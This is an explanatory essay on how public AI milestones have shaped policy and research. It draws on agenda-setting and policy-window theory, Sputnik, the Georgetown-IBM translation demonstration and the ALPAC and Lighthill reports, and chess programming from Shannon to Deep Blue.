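# How famous AI milestones have shaped policy and research, from machine translation and chess to the Riemann hypothesis

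## Milestones, attention and policy: the background

The general public has mostly encountered artificial intelligence through single events, such as a program translating a few Russian sentences in front of reporters, a machine beating the world chess champion, or a chatbot becoming a household name within weeks. Here, a *milestone* is an AI achievement that people outside the field recognise as a step forward, whether or not anyone named it in advance. A *milestone narrative* is the story people tell about what the achievement shows and what somebody ought to do about it. The same achievement can lead to different narratives. One observer may take a chess victory as proof that a country leads in computing and must defend its lead, while another may see it as a demonstration of fast hardware that calls for no policy.

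Milestones come in three kinds, which differ in how much warning they give. Some are tests that people set in advance. Researchers had talked about beating a world chess champion for decades before IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997, so people had time to decide what it would mean. Others are surprises. Nobody had announced a test for ChatGPT to pass when OpenAI released it in November 2022, and it became a milestone because of the public's reaction. The newest kind is the *risk threshold*, a level of dangerous capability (or a stand-in for one, such as the amount of computing used in training) at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. The required response is written down in advance, as it never was for chess. But unlike a champion's defeat, which makes the front page, a model can cross a threshold in a company's internal tests, and outsiders may hear of it late or not at all.

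### How attention turns into policy

*Agenda-setting* is the process by which some issues, and not others, get the attention of the public and of officials. The term comes from the journalism researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. In 1972 they reported that the voters' ranking of issues matched the ranking in their news sources' coverage almost exactly. In a later overview, McCombs wrote that most comparisons since then had found a correlation of +.50 or better, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the 1960s as a whole, the correlation between news magazine coverage and what Americans told Gallup was the country's most important problem was +.78.

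Such correlations cannot quite rule out that editors and readers were both reacting to the same war and the same riots. They also measure which issues people think about and do not measure what people conclude. After an AI milestone, one should therefore expect AI to climb the list of public concerns roughly in step with the coverage, but this does not show whether the public will want subsidies or bans. An issue can also reach the agenda without becoming law. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes the two stages and counts adoption as successful only when a government formally selects one idea from among its competitors.

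Also in 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem changes over five stages, which he called the *issue-attention cycle*. At first the problem exists and may worry specialists, but it gets little public attention. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which also becomes euphorically confident that society can fix the problem soon. In the third stage, people realise how much money a fix would take and what advantages some large group would have to give up. Interest then declines, because people get discouraged or bored and because another issue is reaching the second stage. In the long final stage, interest stays low apart from occasional revivals, while the agencies and programmes founded during the enthusiasm carry on.

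Downs was generalising from his impression of the environmental movement. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea by coding 2,071 events in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which accounted for 67 per cent of the activity on the environment but only 29 per cent on natural resources. Activity did not fall back to its old level afterwards. In the five areas where they could compare, it was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before, though this figure is rough because, for areas that peaked in the 1940s, the data reach back only seven years before the peak. They also noticed that Downs never made clear whether people discover the costs before or after the government has acted. The order matters because a new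 law or agency soon has staff, clients and a budget, which tend to outlive the public's interest, whereas if people see the costs first, their enthusiasm may leave nothing behind. Applied to AI, the cycle implies that the excitement after a milestone will fade whatever anyone does, and that its lasting effect depends on whether a law or an institution has been set up by then.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon describes policymaking as three separate streams of activity, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis label problems, policies and politics in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. In the policy stream, specialists draft and redraft proposals, sometimes for years, with no pressing problem to attach them to. The streams meet during a *policy window*, a short period when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal is ready, and politicians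 have a motive to take it up. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that most windows close unused and that advocates need a solution ready before attention arrives, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design one. If Kingdon is right, most laws passed soon after a milestone should have been drafted before it, often for other reasons. Comparing the dates of drafts and milestones would test this.

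Kingdon also wrote about *focusing events*, which are sudden, widely noticed and push an issue up the agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Their effects differed a good deal. According to a summary by the bookseller Woodslane, the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law, while the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, where the damage was less tangible and the debate already polarised, had less effect. Birkland (2018) argued that Kingdon's original notion was too broad, and preferred to keep the term for sudden, unpredictable events that crowd out everything else on the agenda. Such an event gives advocates better arguments even when their proposal stays the same.

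AI milestones fit this definition unevenly. A scheduled, sponsored chess match is hardly sudden, though ChatGPT's reception was. More importantly, a milestone is an achievement, and usually nobody has been hurt. People have to infer the danger because there is no visible damage, so most AI milestones are closer to Three Mile Island than to the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Birkland's cases suggest they will have only a weak effect on legislation unless a stalled bill is already waiting.

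### Sputnik, 1957

Commentators most often compare AI milestones to Sputnik, the polished metal ball weighing 184 pounds that the Soviet Union put into orbit on 4 October 1957. Writers spoke of a "Sputnik moment" for China after the Go program AlphaGo, and later of one for the United States after the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

Sputnik is usually credited with nearly all the changes in American science and education policy that followed it. *Federal Funding of Scientific Research*, a timeline by the Science Coalition, an advocacy group, says the satellite triggered a national strategy of investment in education and research "almost overnight". The teaching site DocsTeach says Congress passed the space and education acts of 1958 "as a result" of worry about Soviet technology. The dates are consistent with this. On 7 November 1957 President Eisenhower announced a new White House post for a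 science adviser, and on 25 November the Senate majority leader, Lyndon Johnson, opened hearings on the satellite and missile programmes. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, which later paid for much early AI research, was created in February 1958. The National Aeronautics and Space Act, which created NASA, followed in July. Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act on 2 September, according to Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007). EBSCO's *National Defense Education Act of 1958* says the act offered college students low-interest loans and put federal money into mathematics, science and foreign languages.

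Historians have challenged much of the familiar story of Sputnik, including the idea that it came as a surprise. The United States and the Soviet Union had both promised satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The satellite itself alarmed people less than the thought that the same rocket could carry a nuclear warhead. Historians disagree about how far the alarm spread, and the historical study *Eisenhower for Our Time* sets out two views. Robert Divine holds that Eisenhower was right to refuse drastic measures but failed to convince Americans that they were safe. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans never panicked, and that politicians and journalists created the crisis with help from scientists and defence firms that wanted government money. If Mieczkowski is right, a milestone can change policy without frightening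 the public, because it may be enough for officials and editors to act as though the public were afraid.

Much of the response also predated the launch. US spending on missiles had risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957. An Army rocket had climbed 682 miles in September 1956, high enough to put up a satellite. American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air* reports that Eisenhower asked for one of these rockets on 8 October 1957 while playing the matter down in public. NASA took over the laboratories and staff of an older agency, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. By NASA's own account, that agency's general counsel played a principal part in drafting the Space Act.

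The education act is the best-documented case because Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, later described how it came about. In an interview with the Senate Historical Office (1983), he recalled years in which the Senate passed bills for school construction and teachers' pay and the House killed them. Opponents could sink any such bill by raising "Reds, race, and religion", as he put it. Shortly after Sputnik's launch, he wrote to his chairman, Senator Lister Hill, that this was their opportunity. The staff then collected proposals from scientific societies and language teachers, and had a list by mid-December and a bill by January. McClure called the result "a collection of proposals from all sorts of people" and took credit for the "God-awful title", which made the bill very hard to attack. Representative Carl Elliott had similar ideas in the House.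 His staff were holding hearings on education legislation when the news of the launch came, as one of them told WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*.

This is close to a textbook policy window, except that the act that passed was not the bill that had been stuck. It paid for loans, science and languages, and left out the general aid for buildings and salaries that the teachers' lobby had wanted most. This could mean that Sputnik changed the policy's content as well as its chances of passing, but Marion Folsom, Eisenhower's secretary of health, education and welfare, recalled that the administration had decided to turn to mathematics and science before the launch, because fights over desegregation had made a construction bill hopeless. Folsom and McClure were both recalling their own success, so neither account is neutral. Still, Bryn Mawr College's *Education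 in Crisis* points to a magazine article on "The Coming International Brains Race" from November 1956, eleven months before the launch. Ponte (2016), in *The First Line of Defense*, goes further and treats the act as the culmination of nearly a century of development.

### Sequence and cause

A law passing after a milestone is weak evidence that the milestone caused it. Congress always has many bills in progress, so some law that looks relevant will pass in the year after almost any striking event. The milestone and the law may also share a cause. Heavy Soviet investment in science, for example, contributed to both Sputnik and the earlier American worry about schools. The people who tell the story afterwards often gain from it, too. McClure tied education to defence because that would get the bill through, and an agency that owes its budget to a crisis has little reason to play the crisis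 down. Memory is also biased, since people remember the milestones that laws followed and forget the rest.

Better evidence shows a change in something that had been stable, as with Sputnik. According to the official Senate history quoted in STS Infrastructures, the House let education bills die in each of the three Congresses before the launch, and one became law within eleven months of it. McClure thought someone else would have had the same idea a week later, which makes him, but not the satellite, dispensable.

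Four questions help to separate what a milestone caused from what merely came after it.

Drafts, hearings and budget requests that predate a milestone are evidence that the policy response was already under way. There are plenty from before Sputnik, and the satellite mostly affected the timing of the bill and how it was labelled.

Governments often announce totals that include money they already planned to spend, so a single figure is of little use without the figures for earlier years. The budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for university research, is an example. It was $16.0 million in 1956, $38.6 million in 1957, $49.5 million in 1958 and $132.9 million in 1959. Sputnik probably explains only part of the $83 million rise from 1958 to 1959, because the budget was already growing quickly. It more than doubled in the 1957 budget year, which closed in June, before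 the launch. From 1952 to 1957 it grew by an average of 62 per cent a year, and at that pace it would have reached about $101 million in 1959 without Sputnik. If Congress had instead kept adding $22.6 million a year, as it did in 1957, the 1959 budget would have been about $84 million. On these crude assumptions, Sputnik accounts for roughly $32 million to $49 million of the 1959 budget, or about half of the $83 million rise.

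*Did the milestone measure what the response addressed?* Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, it needed one partly because its engineers could not yet make their instruments small and light. Their warheads did not fit the nose cone, and their guidance lagged behind American guidance. Eisenhower knew from U-2 spy plane photographs that their long-range missiles were still in early testing, but he could not say so without exposing the flights. None of this showed how well American children were learning algebra, yet much of the response went to schools, and some of them changed what they bought to fit it. A speaker in the Congressional Record for 1961 described a school whose handsome library had no reference books, but which had stocked up on scientific equipment because the federal government matched every dollar. The same question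 applies even more strongly to AI, where a win at a board game is poor evidence of whether a system could help someone make a weapon.

Attention, funding and institutions last for different lengths of time after a milestone, so the same case can look like a success by one measure and a failure by another. Sputnik burned up on 4 January 1958, after 92 days in space, but the student loans that followed it continued under later names until 2017, and NASA still exists.

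## Machine translation and the first funding cuts, 1954–1973

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated some Russian sentences into English. The demonstration made the front pages of American newspapers, most of whose readers had never heard of an "electronic brain" doing anything besides arithmetic. US agencies spent millions of dollars on machine translation over the next decade. A committee set up at the agencies' request then compared translations from the latest systems with those from 1954 and found the older ones more readable. Within ten years of the committee's report, the government was funding no machine translation projects.

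### The demonstration

A 1949 memorandum by the mathematician Warren Weaver prompted several university groups to work on machine translation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held the first conference on it in June 1952. Léon Dostert, who had been Eisenhower's wartime interpreter and now ran Georgetown's language institute, attended as a sceptic. According to the machine translation historian John Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Dostert left convinced that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. He took the idea to Thomas Watson of IBM, a friend since the 1930s. The linguist Paul Garvin wrote the language rules, and IBM's Peter Sheridan programmed them.

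The system had a dictionary of 250 items (word stems and endings) and six rules. Each item had at most two English equivalents, along with codes that determined which one to print and when to swap the order of neighbouring words. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for instance, can mean "coal" or "angle". The program chose between them by checking the code on the next item. The ending *-a* carried the code for "angle" and *-ya* the code for "coal". The program never checked more than a few items away, and it did not identify nouns or verbs.

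Dostert and Garvin chose more than sixty sentences, mostly on organic chemistry, that the rules could handle. Many were variations on a few patterns, such as "TNT is produced from coal" and "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine". None contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause, and few needed "the" or "a", which Russian lacks. With a bigger dictionary, the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same shape. This was less true of the sentences on general subjects, because Garvin had written codes specially for them. In "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", the Russian verb can also mean "constitutes" or simply "is". The program printed "appears" because the dictionary entry for "Vladimir" carried a code that required it, so it would have mistranslated a sentence stating that Vladimir was a director.

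Reporters found the chemistry dull and mostly quoted the general sentences, so the public saw the part of the system that was hardest to extend. They were struck that the operator knew no Russian. Dostert told them that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might be converting meaning in important fields of several languages, and that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected a special translating computer in three to five years. The *New York Herald Tribune* added that the machine would one day be able to translate a sentence about a woman who "taxied her plane on the apron", which Hutchins thinks was the journalist's own idea.

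Dostert called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the Wright brothers' first flights, and cautioned that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get out an English one. Newspapers printed this too, but the forecast made the stronger impression. Other researchers, many of whom first learned of Georgetown's translation work from the press, disliked the publicity and suspected that the machine had stored some of the sentences whole.

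### Who paid, and when

Dostert wanted to attract funds, and Hutchins describes money from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose director was Dostert's friend, as the demonstration's immediate result. But in an earlier account, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (2004), Hutchins wrote that Georgetown had no official support until June 1956, and that the grant then seemed to be a response to Soviet interest. The list of grants in *Language and Machines* (1966), by the government's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), supports the 1956 date. Georgetown's first entry is a $100,000 grant dated 29 June 1956, of which $65,000 was CIA money passed through the National Science Foundation.

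American publicity helped to start the Soviet machine translation programme. Dmitri Panov, director of the Soviet Institute of Scientific Information, visited IBM in New York early in 1954 and apparently saw a demonstration. His survey of the subject that October persuaded the KGB to support research, and by 1956 his colleagues had a prototype with about a thousand words in each language. The Soviet programme then became a reason to fund American research.

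By 1965, on the committee's figures, the Air Force had spent $9.6 million, the National Science Foundation $6.6 million, the Army and Navy $2.3 million between them, and the CIA $1.3 million in direct grants to Georgetown, for a total of $19.8 million. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks the true figure for American research on machine translation was nearer $12 million or $13 million, because the Air Force spent perhaps two-thirds of its money on computer equipment and the committee also counted linguistics research that had little to do with translation.

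The demonstration does not account for all of this. The Navy's entry begins in 1953, and at the MIT conference a Defense Department official had already predicted that his department would pay. Hutchins lists MIT and the University of Washington among the groups that the demonstration stimulated, though by his own account both were working on translation before it. The demonstration probably made sponsors more generous and less inquisitive. Hutchins writes that the Defense Department and the CIA accepted the forecasts far too uncritically. They wanted to read Soviet science in quantity, and sixty hand-picked sentences were poor evidence that a machine could do that.

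### The ALPAC report

In April 1964, a decade after the demonstration and well past the five years Dostert had predicted, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the request of the three main sponsors. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. Its members included linguists, a psychologist, and two former machine translation researchers who had lost faith in the work. The committee decided that the sponsors' motive was practical, so it should judge the research by whether machine translation would be cheaper, faster or better than human translation.

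The committee first asked whether the government was short of translations, and concluded that it was not. The Joint Publications Research Service, which translated for federal agencies, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, and had put more than that in total into mechanising what the committee called "a small and already economically depressed industry".

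The committee compared translation prices per thousand words. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division paid $36 for machine translation corrected by people, $40 for work by its own human translators and $33 for work by outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16, though its price was per thousand English words and the others were per thousand Russian words. The division took 109 days on average to deliver a machine-translated document, while the Joint Publications Research Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. Much of the division's delay came from queues, correcting and printing.

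Uncorrected output avoided some of this expense but was harder to read. In one test on physics texts, people who read raw machine output were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than those who read a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Correction narrowed the gap in comprehension to 13 per cent. A separate experiment by the committee's psychologist, John Carroll, suggested that raw output took about twice as long to read. Once the committee counted readers' time, human translation was cheaper for any document with more than about 20 readers.

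The committee then printed samples of four current systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One system translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", and another translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". Below these, the committee printed eleven sentences from the Georgetown–IBM experiment and invited readers to notice that the older translations were more readable. It called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

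Hutchins has objected to this comparison in all three of his accounts. The later systems translated unsimplified scientific prose, and two of the four were still experimental. The 1954 program translated only sentences chosen to suit it, so any system that attempted ordinary text was bound to look worse. The committee labeled the early text "simple, or selected", but still counted the comparison against the later systems.

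The demonstration also influenced what the committee counted as success. In 1955 Dostert had claimed that his experiment showed people did not need to edit the text before or after the machine translated it. ALPAC likewise defined machine translation as producing useful output "without recourse to human translation or editing", and said that none existed for general scientific text. It therefore treated Georgetown's need to correct its output in 1962 as proof of failure, even though a rough draft for a person to correct might have been a reasonable goal. Hutchins adds that the publicity had led many researchers to adopt the same goal as Dostert and look down on work on aids for translators.

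Reviewers therefore judged the research by a promise that organisers had made to win its funding. The promise was based on easy material, but by the time reviewers applied it, researchers had moved on to hard material. Researchers found it difficult to object because the forecast had helped to fund them, and some kept renewing it. In an interview with Nelson (1967) for the journal *Science*, Ross Macdonald, director of the Georgetown project, admitted that exaggerated claims had soured many people on the field, and then predicted freely usable machine translation "within 4 to 5 years".

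The prices, delays and reading tests would probably have led to much the same verdict even without the 1954 sentences. Victor Yngve, who had led MIT's project, also told the committee that machine translation served no useful purpose without editing.

### What ended after 1966

The committee's nine recommendations were nearly all about human translation: how to evaluate it, speed it up, reduce delays and provide better reference works, with machines as aids. The committee admired a West German military agency where a computer printed a glossary for each text, because translators without one took 66 per cent longer on average. Pierce also recommended that the National Science Foundation spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language by computer. He did so in response to a request made in connection with the Academy's review of the report, prompted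 by fear that sponsors would otherwise cut that work too.

Slocum (1985) wrote that the sponsors followed the advice on translation but cut funding for long-term research in computational linguistics. The National Science Foundation alone had supported a dozen American institutions by 1965. By 1973 only three government-funded machine translation projects remained in the country, and by late 1975 there were none, though the University of Texas project was later revived. According to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*, the foundation did not return to the subject until 1985.

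Doubts about particular projects preceded the ALPAC report, but the report, or the expectation of it, most likely turned them into a general withdrawal of funding. Nelson reported that agencies had already been losing confidence and cutting funds for four or five years. Georgetown's last CIA grant ran out in March 1963, and Hutchins notes that projects at Washington and Michigan had closed in 1962. But ALPAC's own list of grants does not show a general decline. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, then jumped to $2 million in 1964. The National Science Foundation's listed grants totaled about $650,000 for 1961 and $1.5 million for 1964. Even allowing for equipment and pure linguistics in those sums, spending seems to have been near its height when the committee first met. The Air Force then cut back sharply in 1965, while the committee was sitting but before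 its report came out.

Critics thought the committee had judged too narrowly. It considered only the needs of US agencies, chiefly translation from Russian into English, and ignored commercial needs and all other languages. Hutchins blames the committee for an insularity that left later progress to Europe and Japan. Macdonald complained that it had never discussed its findings with his group and had not properly studied the places that used machine translation daily. One was Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where 16 to 20 scientists regularly read uncorrected output. A manager there told Nelson that this output cost no less than human translation but arrived much sooner.

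Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, went further and called the conclusion not strictly justified, because scientists at Oak Ridge and at the European atomic agency Euratom had been offered both kinds of translation and chose the machine's. Yet he also thought the cut "timely", since the programs had gone as far as the computers and linguistics of the time allowed. That seems a fair judgment of the funding decision, but the cut's effect on knowledge is harder to defend. When Jonathan Slocum took over the Texas project in 1979, he was well trained in language processing but, as he recalls in *Later Years*, knew virtually nothing about machine translation.

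People later used the term *AI winter* for periods like this, when sponsors withdraw after disappointed expectations and researchers leave the subject or stop mentioning it. Hutchins writes that for some years an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful". Part of the cycle that Downs described in 1972 is similar, moving from enthusiasm to discouragement. Peters and Hogwood found that federal activity usually stayed above its old level after a peak. Spending on machine translation research instead fell to nothing. One likely reason is that during the enthusiasm of the 1950s, sponsors had funded projects with grants of a year or two and had founded no agency with a permanent staff. The systems that survived were those with users, at Oak Ridge and in the Air Force.

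### The Lighthill report

Britain's cut followed a commissioned review rather than a single public demonstration. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI work, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted it to buy an expensive American computer. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outside opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting. His survey, dated July 1972, appeared in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) with replies from four scientists.

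Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or translating. He judged progress on translation "very disappointing" despite the economic incentive. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called a bridge between the two, was building robots, by which he meant devices that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job. He thought A and C had clear aims and had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. He argued that if B failed, AI could not be considered a single subject, and the council could fund A and C as ordinary engineering and biology.

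Lighthill's main technical argument was about the *combinatorial explosion*. Many AI programs solved problems by searching through sequences of steps. With ten choices at each step, there are a hundred sequences of two steps and ten billion of ten, so a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further in the same time. Writing about programs that prove theorems, Lighthill said the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power" (quoted in Agar 2020, *What is science for?*). He argued that a program could avoid the explosion only if people gave it detailed knowledge of its particular problem, and that its success was then due more to that knowledge than to any general method of intelligence.

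Game-playing was one of Lighthill's examples. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he found that after more than twenty years of research, chess programs played no better than human amateurs. He expected that within 25 years category A would be plain engineering, C would have merged with psychology and neurobiology, and scientists would have abandoned B. That period ended in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat the world chess champion.

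AI researchers protested at once. Donald Michie, who led much of the Edinburgh work, complained that Lighthill was unqualified and too hasty, and eleven Americans signed a letter to Flowers. In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution between Lighthill and three critics. One of them, the American AI pioneer John McCarthy, pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. McCarthy thought most AI researchers would not recognise their work in Lighthill's three categories. Agar found this ironic, because Michie had divided the field in much the same way, into two large areas and a bridge between them, in a report to the council in the mid-1960s.

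Histories of AI have treated Lighthill's criticisms as a major cause of the British winter. An editor's overview on the website that hosts the report describes "a massive loss of confidence" among academics and at the council that lasted almost a decade, but adds that research continued. Agar's work in Lighthill's papers weakens the case that the report was an independent cause. He shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer before he began, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls "quite a strong steer" and connects with the council's worries about cost. Agar also traces Lighthill's argument to a principle he had held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. The council therefore already had doubts, and it picked a reviewer whose general views made a sceptical answer likely. The report may have made the cuts easier by giving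 those doubts public authority and a reasoned case, but it is hard to say that it created the doubts.

Edinburgh's internal quarrels are a rival explanation. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar cites, wrote that the AI group's concentration of talent, its publicity and its freedom from teaching had angered other departments. Lighthill himself told the council's chairman in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh, because it let the university reorganise the work while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He was defending his own record, so his claim should be treated as cautiously as his critics' claims of ruin. In the autumn of 1982 the council began planning a new programme in "intelligent knowledge-based systems". That October the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, who had backed Lighthill's conclusions in print in 1973, co-wrote a paper recommending that Edinburgh's AI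 staff and facilities be significantly upgraded.

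## Chess, 1950–1997

While governments were losing patience with machine translation, and then with AI in general, chess programs kept improving. In 1967 MacHack, a program from MIT, played about as well as a member of a local chess club. On 11 May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in front of television crews from around the world. Researchers had been aiming to do this since the 1950s, and that goal had determined what a generation of chess programmers worked on, but governments hardly reacted when IBM reached it.

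### Why chess became the yardstick

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), by Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, was the first article on the subject. Shannon conceded that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped it would be a "wedge" for similar problems that did matter, such as routing telephone calls, translating languages and making strategic decisions in simplified military operations. He gave four reasons for starting with chess: its rules and goal are exact, it is neither trivial nor too hard, its separate squares and pieces suit a digital computer, and people generally believe that playing it well takes thought. He argued that a machine that played well would "force us either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow what we mean by "thinking".

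Checkers and Go meet the first three conditions about as well. The historian Nathan Ensmenger argues in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) that researchers chose chess over them largely because of the culture around it. Educated Westerners regarded it as the height of intellect, and many early programmers played it. Players had long recorded their games in a standard notation, which gave researchers a large stock of openings, puzzles and master games to feed into a computer. Chess also had numerical ratings. By the 1960s the US Chess Federation was using the Elo system, which rates players by their results against other rated players. A program could enter a tournament and earn a rating, whereas researchers working on language or reasoning had nothing comparable. Chess ratings were in effect an early *benchmark*, a standard test on which AI systems are scored and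 compared.

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod made a lasting comparison when he called chess the *drosophila* of artificial intelligence. He was justifying the expensive computer time he spent on correspondence chess at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics. Geneticists bred *drosophila*, the fruit fly, by the thousand because it was cheap and reproduced quickly, and they learned about heredity in general from it. The physicists still complained that Kronrod was squandering the computer, and he eventually lost the institute's directorship. In the United States, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon put the comparison into print in 1973. He also wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

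Simon had also forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1968 John McCarthy told David Levy, the Scottish champion, that a program would beat him within ten years, and with several colleagues lost a £500 bet on it. Forecasts based on ratings did better. In *Computer Chess* (Dr. Dobb's, 1994), L. S. Coles calculated that the best programs had been gaining about 40 rating points a year and the best humans about two. Extending both trends, he found that they crossed in 1997, at a rating of roughly 2,820. He then suggested that IBM's new parallel hardware might bring the date forward to 1994, but his original extrapolation was more accurate.

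### Minimax and alpha-beta search

A program of the kind Shannon described needs a way to score a position and a way to look ahead. The scoring formula, or *evaluation function*, adds up the values of the pieces (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, one for a pawn) and adjusts the total for factors such as weak pawns and freedom of movement. A positive score favours White.

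The program looks ahead by a procedure called *minimax*. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions to score. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. The lowest scores after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first move, which guarantees +1. A deeper search works back from the final positions to the present one in the same way, taking the lowest score where Black is to move and the highest where White is.

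The number of possible positions makes it hard to search far ahead in chess. One move by one side is called a *ply*, and Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, puts the average number of legal moves in a position at about 35. Looking four plies ahead therefore produces 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, final positions. Lighthill later cited this combinatorial explosion in his criticism of AI as a whole.

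Programmers found in the late 1950s that they could skip most of these positions without changing the result, using a method called *alpha-beta search*. In Shannon's example, suppose the program has already established that White's first move is worth +1. It then finds that Black can answer the second move with a reply that leads to −7. The second move is therefore worth at most −7, and White will never prefer it to the first, so the program can ignore Black's other two replies. Alpha and beta are the two running bounds, one for the score each side can already be sure of.

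The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves, because a strong reply found early cuts off more work than one found late. The best case is a program that always happens to try the best move first. For a tree with *W* moves in each position and a depth of *D* plies, Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that such a program must still examine

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets mean rounding *D*/2 up and down to a whole number. With 35 moves and four plies this is 1,225 + 1,225 − 1, or 2,449, about one six-hundredth of the full count. The exponent halves because one good reply is enough to refute a bad move, so the program need not look at all 35. Put another way, a perfectly ordered search could look eight plies ahead for about twice the work that four plies cost without pruning. No real program has perfect ordering, since a program that knew the best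 move in advance would have no need to search. But rough rules, such as trying captures first, go some of the way.

### Why tournaments rewarded speed

Shannon distinguished type A programs, which examine every move to a fixed depth, from type B programs, which select a few promising moves and follow them further, as people do. He cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon expected type A programs to be slow and weak, but he did not think a machine should imitate a person. Since computers are fast but poor at recognising patterns, he wrote, they should calculate more than people do while still being a little selective about which moves to examine.

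Simon and his colleague Allen Newell valued chess programs as simulations of human thought, so they wanted a program to find good moves the way a person would. Tournaments did not test how a program chose its moves. A selective, or type B, program sometimes threw out the best move before examining it, and one such blunder could lose a game. In the summer of 1970, six programs played in the first computer chess championship, at the Association for Computing Machinery's annual conference in New York. Chess 3.0, written by students at Northwestern University, won all three of its games. The championship ran every year until 1994. Ensmenger writes that programmers almost completely abandoned type B after a successor, Chess 4.0, won the championship with minimax and alpha-beta search.

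Later results supported the same conclusion. In *Computer Chess and Search*, a 1991 review, Marsland called the victory of Belle, a machine with purpose-built chess circuits, perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than made up for an apparent lack of knowledge. Cray Blitz, the 1983 world computer champion, originally searched only selected moves, but its developers dropped that approach when they got a faster computer.

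Faster hardware was attractive because its benefits were predictable. If pruning is close to perfect, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six, the square root of 35. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalled that one of his first goals was to see what would happen if he made a Belle-class machine about a thousand times faster. A thousandfold speedup would add nearly four plies. Coles estimated that each extra ply above master level added about 100 rating points, so Hsu could expect to gain nearly 400 points without any new ideas about chess. Computers were also getting faster by a roughly constant multiple each year, which is probably why ratings rose in nearly a straight line.

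Research into how grandmasters think offered no such schedule. It might take years and make the program play worse in the meantime. Prizes also rewarded winning, whatever the method. In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion, with no conditions about how. In the decade after the Lighthill report, when AI researchers had few successes to point to, a rising chess rating was one that outsiders could understand.

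### Fast fruit flies

Ensmenger thinks this success also held the field back. Historians of genetics have shown that choosing the fruit fly as an experimental organism favoured research on how genes pass between generations and left embryology neglected. Ensmenger argues that minimax had a similar effect. Researchers wrote hundreds of papers and thousands of programs and kept refining the algorithm, but learned little about human thought or about computation in general. Psychologists found that human players rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely on recognising patterns, which is almost the opposite of what the programs did.

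McCarthy had been saying something similar for years. In a 1989 draft dedicated to Kronrod's memory, he complained that chess programming had come to resemble a sport and a business. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review that *Science* published less than a month after Deep Blue's victory, he wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. They would have learned a little science, but mainly they would have produced "very fast fruit flies".

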